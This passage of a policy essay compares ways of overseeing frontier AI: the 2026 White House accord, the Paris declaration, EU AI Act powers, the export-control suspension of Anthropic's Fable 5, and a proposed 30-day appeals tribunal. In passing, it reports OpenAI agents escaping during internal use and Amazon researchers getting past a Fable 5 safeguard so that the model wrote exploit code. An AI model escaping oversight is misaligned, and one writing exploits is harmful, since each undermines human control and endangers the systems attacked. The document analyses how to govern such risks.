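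The study therefore supports a duty to respond more than it supports a bar on release. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a useful precedent. It investigates crashes but can't order changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days by law to reply in writing, with reasons if it refuses. The board then publishes its opinion of the reply. An AI developer could have 30 days to accept a finding and give a date for the repair, or to reject it and explain why. The evaluator would retest any repair and publish the result.

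### What the White House accord requires

OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clauses under which both the internal team and the board committee should make sure problems "are remediated".

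These clauses commit each company to fixing problems, but the company decides what counts as a problem and when it is fixed. They don't require the company to publish the auditor's findings or hold back a model that does badly. The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could apply six different standards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility that its measures may one day become law.

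The companies met officials again on 3 December. According to the White House statement, which CNA quotes, they agreed to these dates:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

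The auditors may start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, which is a little odd. They could usefully spend January criticising drafts, but a board committee that meets that month may have little to review except plans.

The government's assessment will also come early. Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February, the day after the companies' last deadline.

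Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary arrangements can work. He told TechCentral that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because countries faced penalties for ignoring them. The accord has no penalties of its own. It might still have some indirect legal force, since a company that promises audits and doesn't carry them out could face a claim for misleading the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

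### What the Paris declaration adds

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that produced a second voluntary agreement on 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris agreement and the American accord. Google and Meta signed only the American accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris agreement, although its chief executive attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

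The Paris text goes further on publication. Its signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include the results of stress tests. If they do, outsiders will find it much easier to compare models and notice when a developer has not dealt with an old problem.

Developers also promise to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. But the declaration doesn't specify any result that would oblige a developer to shut a model down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes the lack of shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks teeth.

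Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the declaration's content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The declaration already depends partly on regulators, because signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. That commitment means little in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any.

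### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act has legal penalties. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Act's scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending a formal alert.

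The Commission can then "request" that the provider correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The word is misleadingly mild, because refusing can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe

0.03 × €40bn = €1.2bn

The Act does not make developers of general-purpose models wait for approval, so millions of people may be using a model before the Commission acts. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" and accept binding promises from the provider instead of ordering anything. This could fix the problem sooner, but bystanders have no right to take part in the dialogue.

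| | White House accord | Paris declaration | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Not required | Promised for non-sensitive findings | Limited, since most evidence goes to the Commission in confidence |
| Duty to respond | Promised, with no deadline for each finding | General promise to manage risks | Yes, for systemic risks |
| Delay | None | None | No automatic delay |
| Bar on release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
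| Penalty | None | None | Fines |

### The suspension of Fable 5

The United States has no comparable law on frontier models, but in June 2026 its government took two of them off the market. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick placed them under export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight. TechCentral describes this as stretching rules built for physical goods to cover a cloud service. The rules have long covered software too, though online access to a model is a less natural fit.

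Researchers at Amazon had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and showed that less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

If Anthropic was right, suspending its models did little to protect anyone, since an attacker could use a rival's. But Anthropic was losing sales and had a strong reason to play down the problem. Someone with no stake in the outcome could have given the rival models the same code and probably found out within days whether Anthropic was right. No such person had a formal role in the negotiation, which ended with Anthropic restoring access about two weeks later.

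Going to court would have been difficult. US export law exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review of federal agencies. A company can appeal many of them to a senior official in the same department, but the decision normally stays in force during the appeal. A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds what the law allows, but this takes time. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 over export rules that restricted him from publishing encryption code. An appeals panel sided with him four years later, but the court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

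The government may have been right to worry about Fable 5, but it could use the same power just as effectively against a company that had annoyed the president. After the shutdown, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called the order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient. Hassabis's standards body would not remove this power, but it might make a sudden order less likely because developers would have a set procedure for repairing flaws found after release.

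### A secret standard and one official who applies it

Another federal process is more structured but hardly easier to challenge. Executive Order 14409, also from June 2026, sets up a classified test of models' hacking skills. Participation is voluntary, and developers who take part give the government access to any "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside is responsible for catching mistakes. There are also no published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access, so a company the government turns down can't show that it qualified.

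The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations first, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres can handle classified material and don't depend on developers' money. This would be an improvement, but many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that kept contradicting the NSA's director might worry about its next contract, much as an evaluator worries about a developer that can drop it. The centres would need protected funding or a sponsor outside the department.

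### How FINRA and the EU handle appeals

Suppose FINRA's enforcement staff accuse a brokerage of hiding risks from its clients. A hearing officer, who works for FINRA but not for its enforcement department, normally decides the case with two people from the industry. The brokerage then has 25 days to appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. After that it can go to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. Different people review the case at each step, and the SEC and the court are outside FINRA.

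An appeal to the council generally suspends the penalty, but since 2021 the hearing panel has been able to impose restrictions that protect customers in the meantime. A further appeal to the SEC suspends a fine but not an expulsion. This is sensible, because a dishonest broker who keeps trading may do much more harm than a late fine. The weak point is that clients who think the penalty was too light generally can't appeal it, although the SEC can review the case on its own initiative.

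The EU's process has a similar gap. Before acting, the Commission must normally let the AI provider comment, and it must give reasons for its decision. The provider then has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about the provider. But a bystander who wants a court to overturn a decision usually has to show that it concerns them directly and individually, which is very hard when a risk affects everyone.

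### The constitutional dispute over private regulators

A US scheme that copied FINRA would also face a legal dispute about how much public power a private body may have. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest, partly because it gave businesses power over their competitors. Four years later the court upheld a revised law in which industry boards worked under a government commission. Since then the dispute has mostly been about how much control the government must keep.

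In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have closed the business at once, so a later review might have come too late to matter. The court didn't settle whether the rest of FINRA's structure is lawful, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Appeals courts have also disagreed about a private authority that polices horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. In 2025 the Supreme Court returned those cases to the appeals courts, shortly after it ruled in a case about telephone subsidies that an agency may rely on a private organisation if the agency keeps the final say.

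For AI, the safest reading is that a private body may test models and recommend a standard, but a public agency should issue the order. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would avoid the problem at first because joining it would be voluntary. A rival it treated unfairly might have to rely on antitrust law, which can apply when competitors use a private standard to exclude someone. If Congress later required models to pass the Authority's tests, its three founders would be in a position uncomfortably similar to that of the coal producers.

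### A fair appeal in 30 days

An appeal over a frontier model has to be much faster than FINRA's, because a model can be out of date within months. The disputes panel described earlier would still decide whether a test result is sound. A separate tribunal would decide whether the consequence is justified:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agency issues its decision with written reasons. The developer and the public advocate get the full version, and everyone else gets a summary. |
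| 3 | One tribunal member decides whether an order to hold back a model stays in force during an appeal. |
| 7 | The time for appealing ends. |
| 21 | The disputes panel reports on any challenge to the test. |
| 30 | Three tribunal members confirm, change or cancel the decision and publish their reasons. |

After that, either side could go to an ordinary court, but the tribunal's decision would apply unless the court suspended it. If the disputes panel needed its one extension, the tribunal's deadline would move by the same number of days.

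The written reasons should state the result, the danger it points to and why a milder measure would not be enough. In the Fable 5 case, having to explain why a milder measure would not be enough would have forced the government to address Anthropic's point about rival models. Where the reasons are secret, the tribunal could borrow from British immigration cases involving national security, in which a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues against the government on the person's behalf. The lawyer generally can't discuss that evidence with the person afterwards, but this is still better than leaving it unchallenged.

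Tribunal members should have no connection to the agency or to any developer, and the head of the agency should not appoint them. They also need to understand the subject. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal has a legally qualified chair and members with expertise in fields such as economics. A tribunal for AI could have one judge and two technical members, under the same conflict-of-interest rule as benchmark authors.

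The public needs to be able to appeal against a decision that a model is safe, or against an agency's failure to decide. The public advocate should have this right automatically, and an organisation should have it if it can point to a specific way the decision affects it, such as a hospital whose systems the model could attack. Customers who lose access to a model should also be able to appeal, including those abroad. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, users in South Africa lost access too, and TechCentral notes that Hassabis's plan would give African governments no voice in the body deciding which models reach them.

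A successful appeal against a pass is useless if the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Developers can withdraw a closed model, so a closed model could launch during the appeal unless the tribunal saw a serious danger. An open-weight release is permanent, so if an open-weight model is above the danger threshold, its pass should not take effect until the time for appealing has run out and the tribunal has decided any appeal.

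### Stalling and unreviewable orders

Developers can abuse a right of appeal if appealing suspends the order. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and its developer knows it will lose the appeal. A 90-day appeal still brings in $900 million in sales, far more than the lawyers cost. If the order stays in force during the appeal, each extra day costs the developer $10 million, so it will want a hearing as soon as possible.

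Keeping every order in force would create the opposite problem, because an agency could win simply by being slow. The decision on day 3 should depend on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is right, *H* the expected harm per day from leaving a dangerous model available, and *C* the daily cost of holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is better on average if

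p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than C / (H + C). With a cost of $10 million a day and an expected harm of $90 million, the order should stay in force if the finding has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the expected harm is also $10 million, the finding has to be more likely right than wrong.

Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely in three days. The law could instead list the dangers for which an order normally stays in force, such as help with biological weapons or signs that a model is escaping control, and let an appeal suspend orders about lesser dangers. An agency would then have a reason to exaggerate the danger, so the tribunal member should also check that the evidence fits the category the agency claims.

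If the tribunal misses its deadline, a reasonable compromise is to send the case straight to a court, which would have a week to renew the order or let it end. The order shouldn't lapse automatically, because the developer would then gain by submitting more documents than the tribunal could read in time, but it shouldn't continue indefinitely either. The developer should get only one appeal per order unless new evidence appears. A developer that has repaired its model should ask for a retest instead.

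For the most serious dangers, stalling seems the worse risk, because a mistaken release may do irreversible harm, while a mistaken 30-day hold costs money. This only justifies short orders, since a government that can renew them without review could decide which AI companies survive. Even 30 days could ruin a small developer with one product, so the tribunal should hear such cases first. It could also award compensation where officials acted in bad faith, but paying for every honest mistake would probably make the agency too timid to issue any orders.
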